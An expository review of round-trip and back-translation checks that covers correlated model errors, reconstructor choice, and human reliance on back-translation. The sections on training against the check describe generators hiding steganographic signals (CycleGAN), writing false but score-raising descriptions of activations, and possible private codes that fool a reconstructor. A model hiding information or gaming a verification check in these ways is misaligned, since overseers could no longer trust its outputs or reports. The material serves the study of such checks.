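Engineers worried about shared errors long before language models existed. One way to make software more reliable is to have several teams write the same program separately, then choose the output by vote. This offers the most protection if the versions fail independently, an assumption John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from one specification.

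Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million test cases. Most versions were right more than 99.9% of the time, yet at least two failed together in 1,255 cases, about ten times as many as independent failures would produce. Writing the versions separately did not make their failures independent, because some cases were hard for everyone.

Language models have more in common than those students did, since they learn from much of the same text. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions with three wrong options each, the wrong answers matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Across 349 models and a second set of questions, most with nine wrong options, they matched 42% of the time, compared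 with 13% for random choices.

Models from different companies also shared many errors. In the first set, having the same developer raised agreement on wrong answers by only 2 percentage points. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often than two average ones. In the second set, accuracy added about 5 points, a shared developer 7 and a shared architecture 8. Mistakes in the answer key could explain some of the link between accuracy and shared errors. If the key is wrong, two accurate models will both give the true answer, and their agreement will count as a shared error.

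Raw agreement is misleading when models are usually right, so Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, subtract the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent, they would both be right 81% of the time and choose the same wrong answer about 0.3% of the time, so they would agree on 81.3% of questions by chance. A κ of 0 means that they agree no more often than this, and 1 means that they always agree. If they give the same answer 88% of the time, κ is 0.36. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option.

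Goel and colleagues found that models' errors became more alike as the models became more capable. When nine models judged answers without an answer key, they gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative, Qwen2.5-7B, as correct, but 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on the same questions.

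A comparator in a round trip is less exposed to this problem, because comparing two texts doesn't require knowing the answer. In a study by Burkert and colleagues, the three judge models gave translations by models from the same company an average advantage of only 0.025 points on a scale from 1 to 5.

Studies from 2026 found overlapping errors in several other tasks:

- On questions about Colombian law, models that answered incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.
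- For questions about images, *Hidden Clones* (2026) reports an error correlation of 0.67 between models of the same family and 0.53 between models of different families. Its 17 models had the statistical value of fewer than three independent voters.
- In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Some of this must come from events that surprised everyone, since an unexpected outcome makes all sensible forecasts wrong in the same direction.

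These studies show that independence is a poor assumption, but they don't measure how often a round trip hides an error. The models all answered the same question, whereas a generator and a reconstructor do opposite tasks. Two models might both translate "billion" as "billón", yet one of them might correctly translate "billón" back as "trillion". Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, point out that Goel and colleagues did not test pairs of generators and verifiers.

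### The same model or a different one

Frontull and Moser (2024), in *Rule-Based, Neural and LLM Back-Translation*, trained three systems to translate in both directions between Italian and Ladin, a language with about 30,000 speakers in the Italian Alps. All three started from the same network, but one learned from translations by a neural system, one from translations by a rule-based system and one from translations by GPT-3.5. Frontull and Moser then translated 10,000 Ladin sentences into Italian and back with every pairing of the three trained systems. The table gives the BLEU scores out of 100.

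| System that translated into Italian | Back with the neural-data system | Back with the rule-data system | Back with the GPT-data system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural-data system | 70.6 | 58.6 | 63.9 |
| Rule-data system | 70.8 | 80.1 | 70.4 |
| GPT-data system | 63.7 | 57.1 | 72.3 |

In every row, the score was highest when the same system translated in both directions. Same-system pairs averaged 74.3 and mixed pairs averaged 64.1. For trips that started from Italian, the averages were 66.1 and 57.7, and each system's translations again scored highest when the same system translated them back, though in one case by only 0.1 points.

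Each row uses the same Italian text, so the differences within a row come only from the reconstructor. With a pass threshold of 65, the neural-data system's average score would pass if it reconstructed its own translations and fail if either of the other systems did. Yet the three systems were about equally good at translating a separate legal text into Italian, with BLEU scores of 21 to 23.

The round-trip sentences also came from the training data. Each system had learned to translate an earlier system's Italian versions of these sentences back into the original Ladin, and that earlier system had learned from the same kind of data. This training probably increased the advantage of same-system pairs, which might be smaller on new sentences.

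Nobody rated the Italian translations, so the higher scores could mean more false passes or fewer false alarms. The explanations of financial certificates described earlier had the same ambiguity. The *claimcheck* study had labels, and using one model for both the description and the judgement made little difference there. But that test combined the reconstructor with the judge, and the errors were planted, so it couldn't measure errors that a generator and a reconstructor share.

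For code, Allamanis and colleagues used the same model for both steps, as did IdentityChain, so their scores can't show how a different reconstructor would have affected the results. For captions, the reconstructor is normally a separate image model, but it can still share the captioner's errors. For example, an image model trained on another model's captions could reproduce that model's misuse of a word.

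None of the comparisons above ran a test that would settle the question. In such a test, people would mark the unfaithful outputs in a sample of a generator's real outputs. Researchers would then count how many of those pass with each reconstructor, at thresholds that give the same rate of false alarms. Reliably distinguishing a 40% pass rate from a 30% one would take roughly 350 unfaithful outputs per reconstructor. If one output in ten is unfaithful, people would have to read about 3,500 outputs to find that many.

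### Using a model from another family

Using a reconstructor from a different model family is a reasonable precaution against shared errors, but the evidence suggests the benefit is modest. In *Hidden Clones*, errors were about a fifth less correlated across families than within them. If the shared errors in the earlier worked example fell by the same proportion, from 50 to 40, the unfaithful share of passing outputs would fall only from 6.7% to 5.7%.

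Model family is also an imperfect guide to whether two models share errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that models from different families did not consistently make more varied errors. Changing only the training seed helped even less. Two judges with the same base model and different seeds had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Measuring the overlap on a sample of known errors is therefore safer than inferring it from the developer's name.

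Pavlíček and colleagues directly tested the use of a model from another family, though for fact-checking. In their system, two roles proposed quotations as evidence about a claim, and an auditor judged each quotation without knowing what it was meant to prove. Using a larger auditor, or one from another family, did not make the system's definite verdicts more accurate; 77% to 81% were correct. It also did not make them more independent of an ordinary judge model's verdicts. The models were fairly small, and the test had only 300 claims.

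The second model's ability may matter more than its origin. *Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols* (2026), which turns laboratory instructions into robot commands, concluded that a different model helped when it was good at checking, not just because it was different.

### Using a weaker or more literal reconstructor

A reconstructor with less knowledge of the subject should repair fewer errors, but one that is also weaker in the language will reconstruct good translations incorrectly and cause false alarms. The ideal reconstructor would be strong in the language but have no prior information about this particular text.

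Oksanen's results partly support this. The untrained model had less knowledge of the manuals and masked fewer errors, but its alert rate on unaltered text was 24%, compared with 17% for the trained model. Similarly, the back-translator with the best translation quality in the competition described earlier didn't give the highest correlations with human ratings.

*MAS-Bai* (2026) provides evidence against using a generally weaker reconstructor. Its system translates Bai, a language of southwestern China, and uses a round-trip score to find drafts that need improvement. Without this step, the final translations had a COMET score of 54.9. With it, the score was 57.9 when the reverse translator had learned from 250 sentence pairs, 60.9 with 1,000 pairs and 62.2 with 5,000. These scores measure the quality of the final translations, not the errors caught, so a stronger reverse translator might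 still have repaired some mistakes instead of revealing them.

The same study also trained the reverse translator on pairs separate from the examples available to the rest of the system. With 1,000 separate pairs, the COMET score was 61.3, about the same as with 1,000 overlapping pairs. In a faithfulness check, separating the data removes one way the reconstructor could learn the expected text.

The Ladin results are only indirect evidence about literal reconstructors. Scores were lowest when the system trained on rule-based translations translated the other systems' Italian back. That system may have exposed more errors, or it may just have misread their style. The renderer is still the clearest case for a literal reconstructor, but renderers work only for outputs written in code.

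### Adding rules and a direct check

A rule that compares numbers and units in the source and the translation needs no reconstructor, so repair can't affect it. Oksanen's rule check caught every planted number and unit error. The trained direct checker missed every change from "Nm", a unit of torque, to "N", and it caught only 4% to 55% of numbers made ten times smaller, depending on the type of number and the training run.

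The rules flagged 0.8% of unaltered passages, but they also rejected 38% of harmless edits, including every change to a thousands separator. Better handling of number formats could probably fix most of these rejections. The rules also failed to recognise equivalent quantities such as 85 Nm and 8.5 daNm. They would miss the "billones" error because the digit 2 appears in both texts.

Together, the rules and the trained checker caught 97% of the planted errors other than removed conditions, and raised alerts on 4% of unaltered passages. This is the strongest result for any remedy here, though Oksanen's Finnish test suggests that many alerts on real translations would be false. Oksanen didn't test whether adding a back-translation would catch any of the remaining 3%.

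A direct check should reduce the problem of repair, because the model compares the translation itself with the source. It doesn't necessarily prevent shared errors, since a direct checker that confuses "billón" with "billion" will approve the faulty translation just as the reconstructor did. A direct check also isn't always better than reconstruction. In *AskQE*, a system that answered questions from an English back-translation was better in every language pair at separating minor from critical errors than one that worked directly from the translation.

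The benefit of a second check depends on whether it finds errors the first one missed. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) compared back-translation with a simpler score for choosing which translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures, people should review. The simpler score was based mostly on how unusual the source passage was and partly on a comparison with other translations. Each method selected 600 of 3,000 passages. Back-translation found 139 major errors and the simpler score found 147, but they had 128 in common, so adding back-translation to the simpler score would have found only 11 more.

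## What happens when models are trained to pass the check

Most of the generators described so far were not rewarded for passing a round-trip check, so their scores were some evidence of faithfulness. For example, captions with more invented objects tended to produce redrawn pictures that looked less like the photograph. Training on the score can weaken the link between score and faithfulness because it reinforces whatever raises the score. Removing an invented cat from a caption may raise it, but so may adding true details about the lighting or choosing words that the image model draws well.

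In the earlier worked example, 100 of 1,000 outputs were unfaithful, and 765 faithful outputs and 10 unfaithful ones passed the check. Suppose training halves the number of unfaithful outputs but also teaches the generator to make almost everything pass. About 950 faithful outputs and 50 unfaithful ones would then pass. The generator would be better, but an output that passed would be about four times as likely to be unfaithful as before (5% compared with 1.3%).

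### A signal hidden in a map

The clearest case of this problem is the nearly invisible signal that Chu and colleagues found in CycleGAN's maps. They trained two networks on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. G turned a photograph x into a map, and F turned the map back into a photograph. The cycle-consistency loss penalized differences between the original photograph and the reconstruction, while a second loss penalized maps that didn't look real.

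These two demands conflict, because real maps don't show the colour of a roof or the position of every tree. Many different photographs therefore have the same correct map. The networks satisfied both by storing the missing details in the hidden signal.

Increasing the contrast in apparently blank parts of a generated map revealed some of this signal. To find out how much the reconstructor depended on it, Chu and colleagues added random noise z to the maps and measured the average change in the reconstruction:

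V = E‖F(G(x) + z) − F(G(x))‖

The change was close to its maximum once the noise had a standard deviation of 3 brightness levels out of 256, too little for a person to notice. Noise that varied less from one pixel to the next had much less effect. The reconstructor was therefore getting most of its information from the finest detail in the map, not from the roads and buildings that a reader would use. Saving the map as a JPEG, which discards fine detail, destroyed the reconstruction.

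Chu and colleagues also pasted a tree onto a grass field in a photograph, first in one place and then in another, and recorded how each tree changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, the reconstruction contained both trees. The changes extended well beyond the places where the trees stood.

In another test, "CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography" kept the reconstructor fixed and adjusted a map's pixels until the reconstructor returned a photograph chosen in advance. This worked with almost any starting map, and the adjusted map looked the same as the original. The adjustment needed shrank as CycleGAN trained, so the reconstructor was learning to respond to fainter signals.

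Filtering out fine detail before the reconstruction can remove the hidden signal. Utz, Weise and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Focus on Content not Noise*, using networks that draw microscope images of cell nuclei from masks, simple pictures that mark where the nuclei should be. In one unfiltered example, the generated image showed a single nucleus, but the reconstructor still recovered almost the entire mask. With the filter, the generated images still differed from the original masks, but the reconstructed masks now matched the images, so comparing them with the originals revealed the generator's errors.

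### Putting a model's internal state into words

Text has no direct equivalent of a filter for fine pixel detail. A generator that writes in words can hide information in its choice of words, their order, or false statements that the reconstructor has learned to interpret. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a text generator and a reconstructor at Anthropic.

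As a language model reads a text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token. This list, called an *activation*, holds information about the token and the text before it, but people can't read it directly. In a natural language autoencoder, a generator receives an activation h and writes a description z of it. A reconstructor, R, receives only the description and tries to return the activation. Both models start as copies of the model under study. The training loss is the average squared distance between the original and the reconstruction:

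L = E‖h − R(z)‖²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the *fraction of variance explained*, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. An FVE of 0.7 means the squared error is 30% of the squared error from always returning the average.

The two models train at the same time. The reconstructor learns to reduce its error on the generator's latest descriptions. Reinforcement learning makes the generator more likely to produce descriptions with a low reconstruction error. A penalty keeps the generator's writing from drifting too far from its initial style, but nothing in the loss rewards true statements.

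Before this joint training, the models went through a *warm start*. Claude Opus 4.5 read passages that stopped at random points and described the features a language model would use to predict the next words. The generator learned to write these descriptions from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to do the reverse. The warm start typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and joint training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. In early experiments without a warm start, some runs increased the FVE but ended in garbled text that the reconstructor could use and people couldn't.

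### Informative descriptions with false details

The descriptions became more useful during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues designed five tests in which they could predict what an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation. Results improved with training for all three Claude models they studied, though some gains were small. On one classification test, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%.

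The descriptions also led to discoveries that could be confirmed in other ways. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model began its answer, so the researchers suspected a fault in the training data. They then found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

Another experiment tested whether the reconstructor interpreted words in their ordinary sense. Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyming couplet about a hungry animal, and the description of its activation at the end of the first line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and reconstructed an activation from each version. They added the difference between the two reconstructed activations to the model's own activation. About half the time,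 this changed the rhyme, and the model ended the next line with "mouse" or "house".

The researchers tested for a private code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. None of these changes reduced the FVE by much, and the effect didn't grow during training. Translation would have broken a code that depended on exact wording, but not necessarily one made of false statements, because a good French translation of a false statement makes the same false claim.

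The descriptions contained many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, one description named a chronicle that did not appear in the passage. Claims about the general theme were more often right than claims about specific details. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, while the FVE rose.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also deleted individual claims and measured the effect on the reconstruction. Deleting a true claim usually did more damage than deleting a false one, so the reconstruction error carries some information about truth. But the results varied too much for the reconstructor to be a reliable check on single claims. Deleting a false claim related to the passage also did more damage than deleting an unrelated false claim. This makes sense, because even the name of the wrong Korean chronicle indicates that the passage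 is about Korean history.

### Starting from false descriptions

In August 2026, other researchers tested how much the warm start mattered by training two versions of the same kind of system on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They used ordinary descriptions by Claude in the warm start for one version, and for the other they told Claude to write false statements related to each passage. Joint training was then the same for both.

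The researchers compared the results on 1,000 new passages. Claude Opus 4.8 split each description into claims and scored how true each claim was of the passage. The researchers called claims that were true of the passage "plausible" because nobody knows for certain what an activation represents.

| | Ordinary warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
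| FVE after joint training | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after joint training | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The system that started from false descriptions ended with almost the same FVE as the ordinary system, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. Joint training barely corrected its claims. In the ordinary system, training improved the reconstructions but made the claims less plausible.

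The researchers suggest two explanations. One is that a few true elements carry most of the information. Even when Claude wrote false descriptions, it nearly always quoted the last word of the passage correctly. Another system, whose warm start used only the final paragraph of each description, which is about that last word, reached an FVE of 0.67, so the rest of the description may matter very little.

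The other explanation is that the false claims vary with the passage in a pattern the reconstructor can learn. If the generator described every cooking passage as about shipbuilding, the reconstructor could learn that "shipbuilding" means cooking, just as it could learn to reverse "left" and "right" in the earlier example. Both explanations could be partly true. Swapping the false paragraphs between descriptions, while leaving the final paragraphs in place, would help distinguish the two explanations. The FVE would fall sharply only if the false paragraphs carried information.

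In a related experiment, the researchers added the same sentence, saying that Carthage must be destroyed, to every description in the warm start. It disappeared within the first 12% of joint training. The sentence used up part of a limited length without helping the reconstructor, because it was the same for every passage. A false claim that varies with the passage can help the reconstructor, so training is less likely to remove it.

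These results come from one small, fairly old model and a fifth of the documents that Anthropic used for the same model. Larger models may do better. In Anthropic's system for Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about themes were plausible, compared with 28% of claims that named a person or other entity and 24% of claims about details. Its FVE was 0.61, lower than that of either Qwen system. FVE scores for different models aren't strictly comparable, but a higher score doesn't guarantee truer descriptions.

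### Captioning models that improved

Training on round trips has worked better for image captions. Bahng and colleagues, whose reward model for scoring captions was described earlier, also used their 398,000 caption pairs to tune the captioning model Qwen-VL-Chat. They trained it to make the caption with the higher round-trip score in each pair more likely and the other less likely.

MMHal tests for invented content with 96 difficult questions about images. A language model scores each answer from 0 to 6, with higher scores for informative answers without invented content. Tuning on the round-trip preferences raised the average score from 2.99 to 3.11. Tuning on preferences from GPT-4V, which judged answers directly, raised it to 3.32. The GPT-4V data included many kinds of questions, which may have helped on a test made of questions. On DeCapBench, which tests whether captions are correct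 and complete, the model scored 26.5 before tuning, 28.0 after tuning on the GPT-4V preferences, and 30.6 after tuning on the round-trip preferences.

Bahng and colleagues fixed their preferences before the tuning began, so the captioning model couldn't experiment with new ways to raise its score. *CycleCap* describes a method that does allow this. The captioning model writes eight captions for each photograph, and Stable Diffusion 3 draws a picture from each. The captions whose pictures look most like the photograph, according to DreamSim, become more likely. Each caption's advantage is

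A = (R − R̄) / s

where R is its similarity score, and R̄ and s are the average and standard deviation of the eight scores. A penalty discourages the captioning model from moving far from its original behaviour.

The researchers applied this method to four models, using about 83,000 photographs. The table gives their MMHal scores.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-1B | 3.29 | 3.36 |
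| Qwen2-VL-2B | 3.63 | 3.71 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3.78 | 4.09 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 3.85 | 4.02 |

All four improved, but the smaller gains are weak evidence. An increase of 0.07 over 96 questions is fewer than seven points in total, which two or three better answers could explain. On a second hallucination benchmark, Hall-Bench, InternVL3-1B rose from 47.2 to 49.3, but Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which had gained the most on MMHal, fell from 57.5 to 56.0.

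There is stronger evidence that the captions became more complete and, in some respects, more accurate. On a benchmark that compares captions with human annotations, Qwen2-VL-7B's score for the number of objects rose from 60.7 to 65.1. The same model scored 60.0 after tuning on Bahng and colleagues' preferences.

The captions also became much longer, and some of the additions were guesses. One photograph shows a man in a red suit with his arms spread. After training, the caption added that he might be "a villain or a charismatic leader", which no one could confirm from the picture. Such a phrase could still raise the score if it led the image model to draw a pose or expression closer to the original.

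The choice of similarity measure made a large difference. The researchers trained Qwen2-VL-2B with three such measures and tested it on MMHal and on CapsBench, where a language model answers questions about a picture after reading only the caption.

| | MMHal | CapsBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.63 | 69.70 |
| Trained with LPIPS | 3.49 | 64.05 |
| Trained with CLIP | 3.94 | 71.16 |
| Trained with DreamSim | 3.71 | 72.11 |

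LPIPS mainly measures visual structure, and training with it made both scores worse than before, possibly because it rewarded captions for chance similarities in layout. The reconstructor was the same in all three cases, so keeping it fixed was not enough to make the training safe.

### The claim that only faithful explanations can succeed

Rodriguez and colleagues trained a generator to explain machine-checkable certificates in English. They argue that the generator can minimise the round trip's cycle loss only by basing its explanations faithfully on the certificates.

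The earlier argument about swapped labels shows that this isn't true in general. If the generator always swapped two step names, such as KYCVerification and SanctionsScreening, and the reconstructor always swapped them back, the cycle loss would be as low as with correct names. But an auditor reading the explanations would mistake each step for the other.

Rodriguez and colleagues tested for a private language. They altered the explanations before passing them to the reconstructor, then counted how many of the 420 certificates it still reconstructed without a wrong fact. They used a single version of the system, before selecting among 37 ways of writing each explanation.

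| Change to the explanation | Certificates without a wrong fact |
|---|---|
| None | 61.7% |
| Two step names exchanged at random | 17.1% |
| Words shuffled | 6.2% |
| All content replaced with random words | 0.0% |

The results support the conclusion that the reconstructor relies on the visible text, but they don't show that it understands the text as a person would. A reconstructor that undoes the generator's swap of two names also depends on the names and their order, so the same three changes would ruin its reconstructions. A more informative test would change the wording but keep the ordinary meaning, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' paraphrases did. Paraphrases would still leave the names swapped, so detecting the swap would also require comparing the explanations with the certificates, or giving the explanations to a reconstructor that had never trained with this generator.

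Besides the cycle loss, training penalises the generator for departing from reference explanations, which use the correct names. This penalty guards against exchanged names, because exchanging two names would increase it without improving the reconstruction. Rodriguez and colleagues report that training collapses without the references, because the generator's first attempts are unintelligible and the reconstructor learns nothing from them. They nevertheless suggest that future versions could train on the round trip alone, which would remove this safeguard.

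They also suggest resetting the reconstructor from time to time to prevent a private language. This could disrupt a fragile code, but a new reconstructor that learned only from the generator's explanations would learn the same swapped names.

### Frozen and jointly trained reconstructors

Both captioning projects used a frozen reconstructor, which had already learned the usual meanings of words and couldn't adapt when the captioning model misused them. If the captioning model started calling red objects blue, the reconstructor would usually produce blue objects, and the score would fall. In CycleGAN, by contrast, the reconstructor could learn to reverse any consistent change the generator made.

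Freezing the reconstructor doesn't rule out hidden signals, however. Chu and colleagues got their adjusted maps to work on a fixed reconstructor, but they could change every pixel slightly and calculate exactly how each change would affect the result. A captioning model has fewer opportunities to hide signals, because it can change only whole words and learns only from a score for each caption. It can still learn to exploit the image model's tendencies, such as drawing certain phrases in a certain style.

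A reconstructor can also keep learning without learning to help the generator pass, if it is trained for a different goal. *Ask, Solve, Generate* by Thawkar, Venkatraman and colleagues (2026) describes a model that draws pictures and checks them. The checking part captions each new picture and compares the caption with the prompt. It also answers questions about the new picture and about the photograph that the prompt described. These results are used to train the drawing part. The checking part is trained separately to give consistent answers to reworded questions about real photographs, so it gets no reward when a generated picture passes.

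On GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain the requested objects, numbers, colours and positions, the scores of three such models each rose by 3 percentage points. The score of one of them, BLIP3o-8B, rose from 84% to 86% when the checking part stayed frozen and to 87% when it kept learning. This is the closest these studies come to directly comparing frozen and changing reconstructors, but the changing one did not train on the reconstruction error. None of the studies compared a frozen reconstructor with one that learned from that error, using the same generator, so they don't measure the effect of joint training by itself.

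Limiting how much the generator can change also seems to help. Thawkar and colleagues trained only a small set of added parameters, equal to about 0.8% of the model's parameters. When they trained the whole model with the same rewards, its GenEval score fell to 83%, below where it started. *CycleCap* and the natural language autoencoders limit change with a penalty, and the certificate system limits it with reference explanations.

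Such limits keep an output close to its starting point, so they favour accurate outputs only if the starting point is accurate. The Qwen system with the false warm start wrote readable English throughout, but keeping its style close to the original descriptions could not make it truthful, because those descriptions were false. The certificate system's references were correct, so staying close to them favoured correct explanations.

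A truth test that isn't used in training can reveal when a better score no longer means more truthful output. In the ordinary Qwen system, the FVE improved steadily, but a separate test found that the share of plausible claims had fallen by almost two-thirds. The certificate system had no such test. Its final figure of 90.0% came from the reconstructor that had trained with the generator. The captioning projects used outside benchmarks, which revealed the damage from LPIPS. But if developers repeatedly choose the version that scores best on an outside benchmark, that benchmark gradually becomes part of the training too, and they need a new one for the final test.

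## How people use back-translation

People who check their own messages by back-translation compare the original with the back-translation themselves. Because they know what the message is for, they can tell a harmless rewording from a dangerous mistake, a distinction that similarity scores often don't reflect. But they can judge only what appears in the back-translation.

### Writing in an unknown language

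Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021), in *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, asked 52 English speakers to fill in web forms in Czech or Estonian, for example to make a special request to a hotel. Each participant saw the message to send, wrote it in English, and could keep rewriting the English until the machine translation seemed right. Depending on the form, the system could show a back-translation, suggest paraphrases, or highlight words that a quality estimation program, a kind of direct check, flagged as possible causes of errors.

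Participants completed 2,486 forms and rated their confidence in each translation from 1 to 5. Native speakers then rated the translations. Back-translation raised confidence by 0.6 points but didn't significantly improve the translations. Across all forms, the correlation between confidence and overall quality was only 0.14.

The translations averaged 4.19 out of 5, so there was little room for improvement, and some of the extra confidence may have been justified. The drafts suggest another reason why quality barely changed. In about a third of the forms, participants had written at least one complete draft before the final version. When back-translation was the only help, the translation's match with the participant's English rose by 0.33 points between draft and final version, but the English's match with the message the participant was supposed to send fell by 0.24 points. A back-translation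 can't reveal that drift, because the participant compares it with the rewritten English.

Some rewrites of the English source improved the Czech translation. "I teach my son English" was translated as if the son were an Englishman, and replacing "English" with "English language" fixed the error. In another case, changing "has expired" to "out of date" made the Czech worse.

### Deciding whether to use a translation

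Doctors who give patients translated instructions have a simpler choice, which is to accept or reject the translation. *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. The physicians read 28 sentences from emergency department discharge instructions, along with Google Translate's Chinese versions, and decided whether to give each translation to a patient who read only Chinese. They first decided without help. Then 35 saw a back-translation, also by Google Translate, and 30 saw a label based on a quality estimate, such as a label saying that the translation kept most of the meaning.

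Three bilingual physicians had judged 13 of the translations inadequate and rated nine as at least a moderate clinical risk. The table shows how often the participants made the right decision on six of those nine.

| Subject of the sentence | Clinical risk | With back-translation | With quality estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy diagnosis and drugs | life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | high | 94% | 53% |
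| Surgeons draining a knee | high | 91% | 37% |
| Drinking enough fluids | moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Cause of a fainting episode | moderate | 80% | 23% |
| Painkiller that causes drowsiness | moderate | 71% | 43% |

The quality estimates caused many of the mistakes. For seven of the nine risky translations, the label indicated that the Chinese kept all or most of the meaning. Most physicians rejected the translation of the epilepsy sentence, which had a label warning of significant losses. A more accurate direct check might therefore have closed much of the gap.

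Back-translation nevertheless failed to improve the physicians' decisions overall. Mehandru and colleagues used a measure that rewarded correct decisions and penalised mistakes, both more heavily when the physician was confident. Scores rose from 11.2 to 19.6 with quality estimates, but only from 7.9 to 8.6 with back-translation. Physicians who saw back-translations did better on inadequate translations and worse on adequate ones, so some of their success with the inadequate ones may have come from being more suspicious of all translations.

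That suspicion would cause more false alarms in ordinary use, where most translations are good. The researchers deliberately chose many error-prone sentences. An earlier study they cite found a risk of significant harm in just 8% of the sentences Google translated into Chinese and 2% of those it translated into Spanish.

Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, compared back-translation with three other kinds of help. They analysed decisions by 72 English speakers who knew little or no Spanish. Each read 20 English sentences about COVID-19 with Spanish translations and decided whether each translation was safe to share with a neighbour or needed a bilingual reviewer. Bilingual annotators had judged ten of the translations safe and ten unsafe. Nearly all the unsafe ones contained a serious planted error, such as a changed or missing detail.

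Each participant decided once without help and again with one of four aids. A quality estimation program highlighted suspect Spanish words, Llama 3 explained the translation's quality in English, or Google Translate provided a back-translation. The fourth was a table of questions about the English sentence, answered once from that sentence and once from the back-translation.

| | Correct before | Correct after | Correct after, unsafe translations only | Changed from right to wrong |
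|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted words | 59.3% | 64.7% | 54.6% | 10.0% |
| Written explanation | 63.4% | 69.3% | 68.1% | 13.3% |
| Back-translation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 62.2% | 7.2% |
| Question table | 65.9% | 76.5% | 68.7% | 7.8% |

Back-translation produced the largest gain and led the fewest people to abandon a correct decision (over-reliance). Its lead over the question table was tiny, just two decisions out of 360 for over-reliance. The question-table group had the highest accuracy, but its advantage over back-translation was not statistically significant. The table also depends on a back-translation, so the main lesson may be that readers benefit from help finding the differences. The weak result for highlighting is less surprising, because participants couldn't read the highlighted words. The explanations came from a 2024 model, and a newer one might mislead fewer people.

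With a back-translation, participants still accepted 38% of the unsafe translations, compared with about 80% of the safe ones. The likelihood ratio was about 2.1, up from 1.4 for the same group without help. If one translation in ten were unsafe, about 5% of the translations people accepted with a back-translation would be unsafe.

### Errors that readers overlook

Repair probably explains only some of those mistakes. The planted errors came from the dataset built for *AskQE*, where GPT-4 could identify the error in the back-translation about 90% of the time. If the proportion was similar for these sentences, most of the errors that people accepted were visible in the English back-translation.

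Readers may have overlooked them or decided that they didn't matter. The annotators' agreement on the unsafe translations averaged 80%. Fluent English may also make readers less careful. Oksanen cites a pilot study in which users trusted fluent but wrong translations more than clumsy ones.

More careful reading wouldn't reveal repaired errors, such as the weakened obligations that Oksanen's trained back-translator turned back into "must".

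The languages in these experiments also had fairly good machine translation. *Evaluating human in the loop strategies* (2025) notes that translation quality is worst for languages with little digital text, such as Haitian Creole. Poor return translations would probably cause more false alarms in those languages.

### Questionnaires and health measures

Back-translation has long been the standard check for translated questionnaires. These translations need to be unusually precise, because patients with the same symptoms should give the same answers in every language. If one translation used a slightly stronger word for "sad", that country's patients could look healthier than another's.

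*Toward Ensuring Health Equity* (Petkovic, Epstein and colleagues, 2015) cites a review that found 31 sets of guidelines and no consensus on the best method. Most recommend back-translation followed by a review committee, which checks that each question will be understandable and work the same way in its new setting, but there was little evidence for these recommendations. One early set, *Cross-cultural adaptation of health-related quality of life measures* (1993), recommends both steps and pretesting.

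According to Petkovic and colleagues' summary of that set and its later revision, the two back-translators should be native speakers of the source language who don't know what the questionnaire measures and, preferably, have no medical background. Such a translator is close to the ideal reconstructor described earlier.

Researchers don't always follow the full procedure. *A COSMIN-based systematic review of the measurement properties of cross-cultural versions* examined five translations of a questionnaire about orthorexia, an unhealthy preoccupation with healthy eating. Four had an adequate back-translation, but only two had a committee review and only two had a pretest.

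An experiment by Epstein, Osborne and colleagues (2015), in *Cross-cultural adaptation of the Health Education Impact Questionnaire*, suggests that a committee is more useful than back-translation. They produced four French versions of an English questionnaire, using back-translation, a committee, both or neither. Fifteen bilingual people compared the versions with the original and ranked the two made with a committee best. The researchers then randomly assigned the four versions to 4,074 patients with arthritis, kidney failure or diabetes. The answers had nearly the same statistical structure in every version, and there were no significant differences on individual questions.

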